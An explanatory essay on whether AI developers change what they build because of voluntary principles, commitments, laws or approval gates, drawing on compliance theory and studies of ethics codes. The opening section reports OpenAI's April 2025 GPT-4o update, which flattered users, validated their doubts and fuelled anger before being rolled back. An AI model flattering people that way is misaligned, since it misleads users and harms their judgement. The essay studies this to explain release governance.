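# Do AI developers act on voluntary principles, or only on binding approval gates?

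## The kinds of rule, and what it means for a developer to notice one

AI principles are published statements of how people ought to build artificial intelligence, for example fairly, safely, openly and with respect for privacy. Governments, professional bodies and companies have issued hundreds of them, nearly all since 2016. In 2023 and 2024 the largest AI companies added public promises about safety testing, and some governments have since passed laws. Researchers disagree about whether any of this changes what practitioners build. A practitioner here is anyone who makes AI systems for a living, including engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from grouping together rules that reach practitioners in very different ways, and from using "noticing" to mean anything from having once heard of a rule to redesigning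 a product.

An ordinary release decision illustrates the differences. In April 2025 OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began rolling the update back within days.

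OpenAI had already written in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, that they shouldn't be sycophantic. It also had researchers working on related problems. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

### What each kind of rule would have put in front of the team

*Voluntary principles* are published statements of how to build AI, with no outside penalty for ignoring them. Google's 2018 AI principles are an example. The Model Spec passage on sycophancy worked much like one, because a member of the launch team could have read it, agreed with it and still shipped the update.

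A *voluntary commitment* is narrower. A named company publicly promises to do specific things, but the promise is not legally binding. For example, The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit new models to a US government testing centre before release. A promise like that would have given the OpenAI team a specific step to complete, provided that somebody had put it in the release schedule.

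*Procurement conditions* are requirements a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found leading firms building responsible-AI criteria into their purchasing. A condition about flattery would have reached the team only if a customer had thought to put one in its contract.

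An *after-the-fact law* binds everyone it covers but doesn't require prior approval; the authorities penalize breaches once they find them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is an example, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines its implementation a year after it passed. Under such a law, the team could still have launched on schedule, and would have noticed the law only through a memo from the legal department or because somebody was worried about it.

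An *approval gate* is a point at which work cannot proceed until someone with the authority to refuse approves it. If a public authority runs the gate, it is a *licensing gate*. For example, according to the James Madison Institute, China's government "holds veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use. If the company itself runs the gate before releasing a model or product, it is an *internal launch gate*.

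OpenAI had an internal launch gate in April 2025. Some of its safety evaluations were "blocking", meaning a bad result could stop a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. The two kinds of test are hard to tell apart from outside because both are called evaluations. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking too, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Under that policy, the testers' unease could have blocked the launch, though a company that runs its own gate can also decide to launch anyway.

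### From a published text to a decision

Before a published text can affect a decision like this one, the company has to adopt it and staff have to turn it into an internal requirement. That requirement then has to become part of a tool or review that the engineers use, and an engineer has to act on it.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed most of this route from inside a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer. He and Papakyriakopoulos extracted 14 requirements from the EU's 2024 AI Act and presented them to eight members of the development team in a 90-minute workshop. The resulting actions went into Jira, which the team already used to track its other work.

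The developers' response to a requirement depended on whom they thought it was for. They welcomed the Act's requirement for automatic logging because they already wanted better records for tracing customers' errors, and one piece of software served both purposes. But they called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and put it, along with formal risk management, in a corner of their planning chart labelled "Money Pit". Requirements of that kind invite *symbolic compliance*, meaning policies, roles or paperwork that satisfy the letter of a rule without changing the product. This is one small company, and its products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so the team was preparing for duties it did not yet have. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

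The route can fail at any step. Adoption may go no further than the organisation's own paperwork. The startup held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but this had not made its developers aware of the Act's requirements, which apply to each system, while the certificate covers the organisation's processes. Turning policy into requirements is also hard. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in several studies from 2024 and 2025 struggled to translate their own companies' policies into daily engineering. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) explain in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that this is because an engineer who knows that human oversight matters still does not know what form it should take, who should do it or at which stage. In the case of OpenAI's sycophancy problem, the failure came a little later, between research on the subject and the launch review.

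Even when a concern reaches an individual engineer, it can fail to influence the system. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI tools against human trafficking, and distinguished four moments: perceiving a concern, judging how much it matters, acting on it, and building the result into a system. One investigator, asked about racial profiling, had almost nothing to say. A technology developer saw the problem but considered ethics the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Another participant wanted to spend time with the future users of a forced-labour tool but lacked the resources. The participants were committed to fighting exploitation, so indifference explains little of this.

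Do-Ngoc and Carmel also object to the idea that a principle passes from one step to the next. They think people work out what a principle means only when they deal with particular data and users, and then revise it. That seems right as a description of how people think, although their evidence comes from interviews with people about their work, not from observing it. The four steps are still a useful list of places to look when a rule has had no effect.

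### Four things that "noticing" can mean

Whether developers have heard of a rule is the easiest measure to collect, but also the weakest. Deng and colleagues separate awareness (recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation) from knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitudes (how much people value it against other priorities, such as speed to market). Awareness has risen. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and later studies find far fewer. Knowledge has lagged, and more than 120 of the 161 papers report that even practitioners with responsible-AI duties often lack the expertise or training. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 20-country survey of AI engineers and lawmakers that also found wide recognition of the core principles, but few practitioners with any formal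 education in ethics.

People may also discuss a rule in a meeting or an online forum. After the startup's workshop, one developer said they saw governance "less like a necessary evil". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos say they do not know whether this change in how the developer talks will last under work pressure. People also talk about rules for other reasons, and one of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees complained that people in the field say "accountability" to get funding.

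Researchers can count changes to code or documents. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ethics guidelines with frameworks for documenting AI and with actual model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish alongside a model. The guidelines discussed almost all the ethical requirements on the paper's list, the frameworks a subset, and the cards only a few. But a new document does not always mean that the product has changed. When the startup checked whether its software told users that they were dealing with AI, as the Act requires, it found that the existing names, icons and introductory messages already did so. The team only had to write that down. This is acceptable, but anyone counting documents would score it as an effect of the law.

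The last measure is whether the product treats people differently, which is what matters to anyone outside the company. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a support chatbot whose designer assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a quick-exit button. Their account does not attribute these features to a published code. This measure is hard to interpret because products also change for good reasons that have nothing to do with any rule. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed the design of AI systems, but it relies on a paper from 2019, when most of the frameworks were only a year or two old. The claim is therefore weak evidence about what has happened since.

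Knowing a principle and acting on it do not always go together. An engineer whose model fails a blocking test may change the product without having heard of the principle behind the test, while another who can recite the principle may change nothing. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and two ran controlled experiments, so most of what researchers know concerns what practitioners have heard of and what they say.

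### How the codes accumulated

In the standard count of the early codes, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. The list includes Google's principles, the OpenAI Charter, the Montréal Declaration from the city's university, and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all of them, and the same word often meant different things in different documents.

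Only three of the documents specifically addressed developers or designers. That figure slightly understates how many were meant for developers, since another 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and companies like Google and SAP employ many engineers. Still, 27 addressed several audiences and 13 did not specify any.

Intergovernmental bodies followed, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) traces a line from the early lists of principles to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the EU AI Act. Meanwhile, companies began to set up what *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes as "responsible AI" or "AI safety" programmes, with risk management, benchmarks and incident reporting. Leading developers then made pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul pledges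 focused on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike most of the earlier codes, these pledges named specific actions, so outsiders could check whether a company had taken them.

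### Why "voluntary or binding" is too coarse

Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 fit poorly with what much of the argument over these texts assumes, that binding rules reach engineers but voluntary ones don't.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. As Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

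Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model to clear such a process.

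The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic; OpenAI itself mentioned only a request. Whatever the reason, a check that was not legally required delayed a launch by nearly two weeks. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it is unclear what a model must do to pass.

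Binding rules can also have little effect on developers' daily work. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations there often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, so the testing stayed improvised. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who works with intelligence data, knew the EU's privacy law well but said, "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have," and otherwise felt free to exploit the personal data of people suspected of abuses.

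Whether a rule is legally binding is therefore separate from its *workflow placement*, meaning whether it appears in the tools and steps engineers already use, at the time they make a decision.

| | In the workflow at the moment of decision | Outside the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| **No legal duty** | OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations; the US review of GPT-5.6 | The Model Spec passage on sycophancy, April 2025 |
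| **Legal duty** | China's licensing gate | Fairness duties in finance and healthcare that nobody had the expertise to carry out |

A rule can also change from one kind to another. One practitioner told CPO Magazine that voluntary security frameworks "gain teeth" when buyers, auditors and insurers start to expect them. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process within a week of the rollback, without any change in the law.

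## What theories of compliance predict

OpenAI added its sycophancy tests without any legal pressure. That is hard to explain with the simplest theory of compliance, which is that companies compare the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty for getting caught breaking it. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars have proposed several other theories, mostly from studying factories, food companies and employers long before AI principles existed. The theories make different predictions about which rules would change what AI developers build.

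### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover everything from murder to tax evasion and traffic violations. For a company deciding whether to follow a rule, the simplest version is that it complies if

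cost of complying < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty.

In an invented example, a safety test would delay a release, at a cost of $500,000. A law enforced only after release requires the test, and a company that skips it has a 2% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, so skipping the test saves the company $400,000 on average. If an approval gate instead blocks the release, worth $10 million, until the company has run the test, the company gains $9.5 million by running it. With a voluntary principle there is no fine and no blocked release, so the company runs the test only if it has some other reason to.

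Under these assumptions, the gate deters skipping the test better than the law does, and it would still work if reviewers missed far more violations. If they noticed a missing test only one time in ten, and the company then lost the release, skipping the test would cost the company $1 million on average. The law would need either a $25 million fine or a 10% chance of imposing the existing fine to make the company indifferent between running the test and skipping it.

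In this simple version, multiplying the fine by five deters offenders as much as multiplying the chance of catching them by five. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and showed that this would follow if offenders like taking risks. But catching more offenders means paying inspectors and investigators, while writing a larger fine into a statute costs very little. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them. A government with a small AI office and a large maximum fine is in a similar position.

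### What the sum leaves out

Becker's model assumes that the person who gains from an offence also suffers the punishment. Its most important omission for AI is that engineers do not pay their employer's fines. Engineers who skip a test may meet their deadline, while any fine comes out of the company's money after some of them have left. Even a fine large enough to worry the board may not affect the engineers unless managers turn it into something they will notice, such as a required review. An approval gate affects them directly because it delays their own release.

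Becker put most other influences, including how law-abiding people are, into a single catch-all variable. It would cover engineers who run a test because they think competent engineers do, or because they consider the rule fair. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) suggests that managers and employees are more likely to find rules reasonable when their own organisation wrote them. Codes of ethics depend almost entirely on motives like these, some of which researchers have tested in experiments.

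Companies also differ in their ability to comply. The threat of a fine doesn't enable a bank to test its software for fairness if nobody there knows how, although it might lead the bank to hire someone who does.

The threat of a damaged reputation can take the place of a fine, but companies in an industry often share a reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived near a plant. The industry therefore had a reason to clean up, but each company had an incentive to leave the work to the others.

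### Symbolic compliance

Deterrence theory assumes that everyone can tell whether a company has complied. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when they can't. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work but doesn't spell out what employers must do to avoid it. To show that they were complying, employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Some of this helped employees, but an employer could do all of it without changing who got promoted.

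Judges then had to decide whether particular employers had discriminated. Discrimination is harder to observe than a grievance procedure, and Edelman found that judges increasingly treated such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court established a similar principle as a formal defence. An employer can defeat some claims of harassment by a supervisor by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer. Edelman calls the wider process "legal endogeneity", in which the organisations that a law is supposed to govern end up deciding much of what it means.

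The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. Laws and settlements require companies to have "reasonable" safeguards or to build privacy into their products. Technology companies responded with privacy policies, impact assessments, training courses and privacy officers. Waldman argues that the compliance staff and outside vendors who interpret the law tend to treat privacy as a legal risk to the company, which leaves engineers with forms to fill in and little reason to change their designs.

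Symbolic compliance can make even a large fine ineffective. Suppose that, in the invented example, $50,000 of documentation would satisfy any inspector. The company will buy the documentation instead of the $500,000 test, even if the government makes the fine ten times larger. A gate has the same weakness if its reviewers only read documents. For much the same reason, Deng and colleagues want AI regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, but that requires a regulator who can recognise a good system.

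### Making companies write their own rules

Regulators can specify a company's methods if companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all, or its results if those can be measured. Often neither condition holds, and for those cases Coglianese and Lazer describe a third option, *management-based regulation*. The law requires each company to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. This falls between a pledge and a licence, because the company decides what the plan contains but is legally required to have one. Advanced AI seems well suited to this approach, since developers' systems differ and change quickly, and nobody can measure most of the harms in advance.

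US meat inspectors, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their own process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records of whether they stayed within it. A plant that exceeds a limit has to find the cause and fix it.

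What the law needs to require depends on what the company stands to gain, as Coglianese and Lazer work out:

| | Company gains by carrying out the plan | Company loses by carrying out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Company expects planning to pay off** | No legal duty needed | Require it to carry out the plan |
| **Company does not expect planning to pay off** | Require it to plan | Require both |

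Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but didn't require them to act on the results. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Apparently these companies had been missing savings because they had never looked for them.

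Requiring companies only to carry out their own plans can discourage them from looking for problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, planning has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the company, so it is worth spending up to $100,000 on planning. If planning also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, its expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning. A frontier developer that has promised to hold back any model it finds dangerous has a similar reason not to test very hard.

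Coglianese and Lazer think that most cases need both duties, which is the hardest combination to enforce. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line it had picked wasn't running, so inspectors only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved first, which is close to a licensing gate. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection.

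### When industries police themselves

The US chemical industry tried company plans that the law did not require. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

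King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is shaky because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence that the programme reduced members' emissions, but they didn't establish that it did harm.

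Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might well have credited it to Responsible Care.

The programme may have done better on accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest it reduced them by 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. Yet members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that also save them money, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while emissions affect its neighbours.

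The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. One possible reason is that auditors can certify a management system without checking how much the plant emits. Another is that, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, auditors who work for the company have some incentive to be lenient.

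*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to police themselves, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. As deterrence theory would predict, facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The theory would not explain why they were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps people feel more bound by a promise they chose to make, or perhaps regulators mostly threaten companies they already have reason to distrust. Facilities with poor compliance records, where the public most needed self-policing to work, were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

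The US nuclear industry offers good evidence that self-regulation can work with a regulator behind it, but weaker evidence that it can work alone. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they faced little competition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish them. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

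The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their toxic releases voluntarily, was less clearly a success. Innes and Sam (2008) cite one analysis that found significant reductions and another in which the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes over time.

### Where the theories disagree

Under all these theories, an approval gate can work if its reviewers can recognise an unsafe product and are willing to reject it. Their predictions differ for weaker rules, and some kinds of evidence can help decide between the theories.

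Deterrence theory gives no reason to expect that reading a code of ethics will change people's decisions when nobody will check and there is no penalty for ignoring it. If it does change their decisions under those conditions, then norms influence behavior independently of enforcement.

When a government passes a vague law with large fines, deterrence theory predicts that companies will change their products, especially if they expect an inspection. Edelman's and Waldman's work suggests that companies will add policies, job titles and documents while their products stay much the same. Counting documents can't show which theory is right, because both predict more of them.

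Moving a check into the tools engineers already use, without changing the penalty, is a good test of whether workflow placement matters, but only if the check costs as much as before. If automation cut the cost of the invented test to $80,000, even the weak law would be effective, and deterrence theory would explain why. If engineers start doing an equally costly check simply because it now interrupts them, the company's weighing of cost against expected penalty doesn't fully explain compliance.

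Deterrence theory predicts that companies will keep voluntary commitments that are cheap or profitable and drop any that would stop a launch, unless outsiders can detect the breach and penalize it. Short and Toffel's results suggest that close outside scrutiny will improve compliance even without a threat of penalties, and that the companies with the worst records will be the least likely to comply.

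## Experiments and pooled studies on codes of ethics

Researchers can test whether an unenforced code of ethics changes decisions by showing it to some developers and not to others. Few such experiments have looked at responsible-AI work, so the closest evidence comes from research on ordinary software development and on companies' own codes of conduct.

### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide people's decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals all had at least five years' experience.

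Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and they were given a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered the same 11 vignettes, each of which described a dilemma and offered two actions and an "unsure" option. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted on a Stack Exchange forum, on topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

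McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either the students or the professionals. They logged how the students used the page showing the code, and excluding the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent thirty seconds on the page did not change the result. They didn't track the professionals, for privacy reasons, so some may barely have looked at the code.

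One vignette asked about writing software that evades a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. The vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met emissions limits only when their software detected an official test. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned that scandal. None of them had said they would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 students had (p = .013).

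McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might therefore work better than giving them a code. That is possible, but the result is only a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign students to be reminded of the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, and students who had just agreed to write cheating software had a reason not to mention the scandal. Only one professional mentioned it, so the professionals' answers can't show whether reminders work better.

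### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A null result is good evidence that a code does nothing only if the study was large enough to notice an effect. Suppose that about half of developers would choose the ethical option without the code. The smallest difference that the professional groups had an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance threshold, is then roughly

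2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.27.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For an effect to be detected with that probability, the code would have had to raise the share choosing the ethical option from 50% to about 77%. For the smaller student groups, of 29 and 34, the increase would have had to be about 35 percentage points.

Those figures are for a single vignette. McNamara and colleagues ran 11 tests, which increased the risk of a false alarm, and they rightly corrected for this. If the code changed responses to only one vignette, the correction would raise the smallest detectable difference among professionals to about 36 points.

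An effect that large would be surprising from a page of principles. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten, though such a code would be well worth having because it costs almost nothing to hand out. On the test-evasion vignette, the professionals' answers are compatible with the code cutting willingness to cheat by 13 points or raising it by 24.

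The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without chose the same answer. The students showed no such gap (45% and 47%), and one difference of that size among 11 comparisons could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the code had an effect.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one. It also compared the code with a general statement about ethics, so if merely mentioning ethics makes people more careful, both groups got that benefit and the experiment could not have detected it.

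### What a vignette leaves out

In one vignette, a developer could either download the company's data to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Nearly all the students chose to stay late (27 of 29 with the code and 32 of 34 without), so the code could hardly have increased that share. The students also only had to click an answer, whereas a real developer would lose an evening by staying late.

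By presenting a dilemma and two ways out of it, each vignette also gave participants some of the help that a code is supposed to give. An engineer hurrying to finish a release may not notice the dilemma, and a vignette can't show whether a code would help that engineer notice it, or whether the engineer would still follow the code with a manager waiting for the release. The results could overstate a code's effect, because people may not act on good intentions under a deadline. They could also understate it, because an engineer could cite a code when refusing a request, which someone filling in a questionnaire alone has no need to do.

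### Companies' own codes

Researchers have studied company codes far more often, with very mixed results, even though an employer can train staff in its code and dismiss those who break it. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) summarises Kaptein and Schwartz's 2008 review of 79 studies. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

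A tally like that is hard to interpret because it weights small and large studies equally and counts studies too small to detect an effect as evidence that codes don't work.

Kaptein thought the results were mixed because most researchers had asked only whether a company had a code. He surveyed 2,390 people at US organisations with more than 200 employees, asking how often in the past year they had known colleagues or managers to misbehave. Whether respondents knew of a code explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Adding the code's content, how the company communicated it and how managers behaved raised the figure to 30.4%.

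The conduct of local managers, such as an employee's own supervisor, had the strongest relationship with misconduct. Clear and useful communication about the code was also associated with less misconduct. But once Kaptein accounted for the other factors, employees who more often heard about the code reported slightly more misconduct. Where both senior and local managers did little to support the code, nothing else about the code was significantly related to misconduct.

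Much of this is plausible, but the 30.4% probably overstates what managers can achieve. The same people rated their managers and reported the misconduct, and one question was whether managers "would never authorize unethical or illegal conduct to meet business goals". Anyone who had seen a manager authorize such conduct would report misconduct and also rate the manager badly, so the survey partly measures the same thing twice. Kaptein also warns that companies may adopt a code because they already have a problem, and that employees who know the code may be better at spotting breaches.

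### Two pooled analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis avoids the worst problems of a tally by combining the numerical results of many studies. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled research on unethical decisions at work. It found that having a code of ethics made no detectable difference to people's choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices.

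Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, used 36 studies from before 2004 and reached a more favourable conclusion about codes themselves. The table gives her estimates for individuals in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean more ethical answers or behaviour.

| | Having a code | Enforcing the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging whether an act is wrong** | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) | 0.18 (−0.07 to 0.42) |
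| **Saying what one would do** | 0.28 (0.01 to 0.55) | 0.38 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| **Behaviour** | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | No estimate |

These effects are small. If half of the people without a code would choose the ethical option, an effect of 0.28 means that about 61% of those with a code would. McNamara and colleagues would have needed more than 300 developers in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, so their null result neither contradicts nor supports Schell-Busey's estimate. Schell-Busey also left out studies of professional codes like the ACM's. Most published AI principles resemble those codes more than an employer's, because their writers can't discipline the engineers who read them.

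The disagreement between the two meta-analyses is harder to explain, but one likely reason is that companies with codes are also better run in other ways. In nearly three-quarters of the studies in Schell-Busey's meta-analysis, researchers asked people whether their company had a code and compared the answers. Such comparisons can mislead. In Kaptein's survey, employees who knew of a code reported less misconduct, but the relationship disappeared once he accounted for how well the company communicated the code.

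If that were the whole explanation, codes should look less effective when researchers assign them at random. They do for behaviour, where the three randomised experiments averaged 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other studies averaged 0.23. The pattern reverses for judgements, where the average was 0.49 in the randomised studies and 0.08 in the rest. These averages come from very few studies, but they fit the idea that a code can change what people call wrong without changing their behaviour much.

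The age of a study may matter too. Having a code presumably distinguished a company more when fewer companies had one. By 2008, 87% of the world's 200 largest companies had one, according to a survey that Kaptein cites.

The two analyses' findings on enforcement differ less than they appear to. Schell-Busey's estimates of its effect on individuals were not statistically significant, but each came from only three or four studies, and her estimate of its effect on what people say they would do was larger than her estimate for merely having a code.

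### Enforcement and colleagues

Later experiments suggest that enforcement does matter, though not for everyone. In *Good apples in good barrels*, Slaughter and colleagues (2020) showed people a code of conduct in a laboratory and then gave them a chance to earn extra money unethically. Those who had seen the code strictly enforced misbehaved less, but only if they were conscientious. People who knew about a code but had heard nothing about its enforcement treated it much like one they had seen weakly enforced. If developers respond the same way, they would assume that most AI principles are weakly enforced, and they would usually be right.

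Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, asked 374 people about a manager who receives a gift from a company bidding for a contract. They varied whether the employer's code clearly prohibited gifts, whether the punishment was dismissal or a warning with some training, and whether colleagues kept their own gifts or returned them. The colleagues' behavior had the strongest effect.

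When colleagues kept their gifts, a clear code reduced people's willingness to do the same only if strong punishment backed it. Strong punishment without a clear rule could backfire. Participants were again responding to an imaginary situation, and refusing a gift is simpler than deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Still, colleagues' influence is a problem for any principle under which an engineer should slow down while the rest of the team ships.

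### Telling developers to store passwords securely

In another set of experiments, researchers gave developers a specific instruction and then examined their code. The developers had to build the part of a website where new users register. A site should store passwords in a form that nobody can read back, usually by hashing, which scrambles each password irreversibly, and salting, which adds random data first so that identical passwords don't produce identical results. If the developer forgets to hash them, anyone who steals the database can read every password. The site works equally well either way, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake, and the same is true of mistakes in a good deal of work on AI safety and fairness.

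Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) began with 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, and a second study brought the total to 40. Half of the students were told to store the passwords securely, and the other half got a task description that didn't mention security. None of the 20 students without the instruction stored them securely, although two tried and gave up. Of the 20 with the instruction, 12 achieved some level of security, a difference of 60 percentage points, which a sample of 40 is large enough to detect.

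Of the 28 students who failed to store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a start-up that had lost its only developer. They hired 43 freelancers, who thought they were working on a real photo-sharing site, and again told only some of them to store passwords securely.

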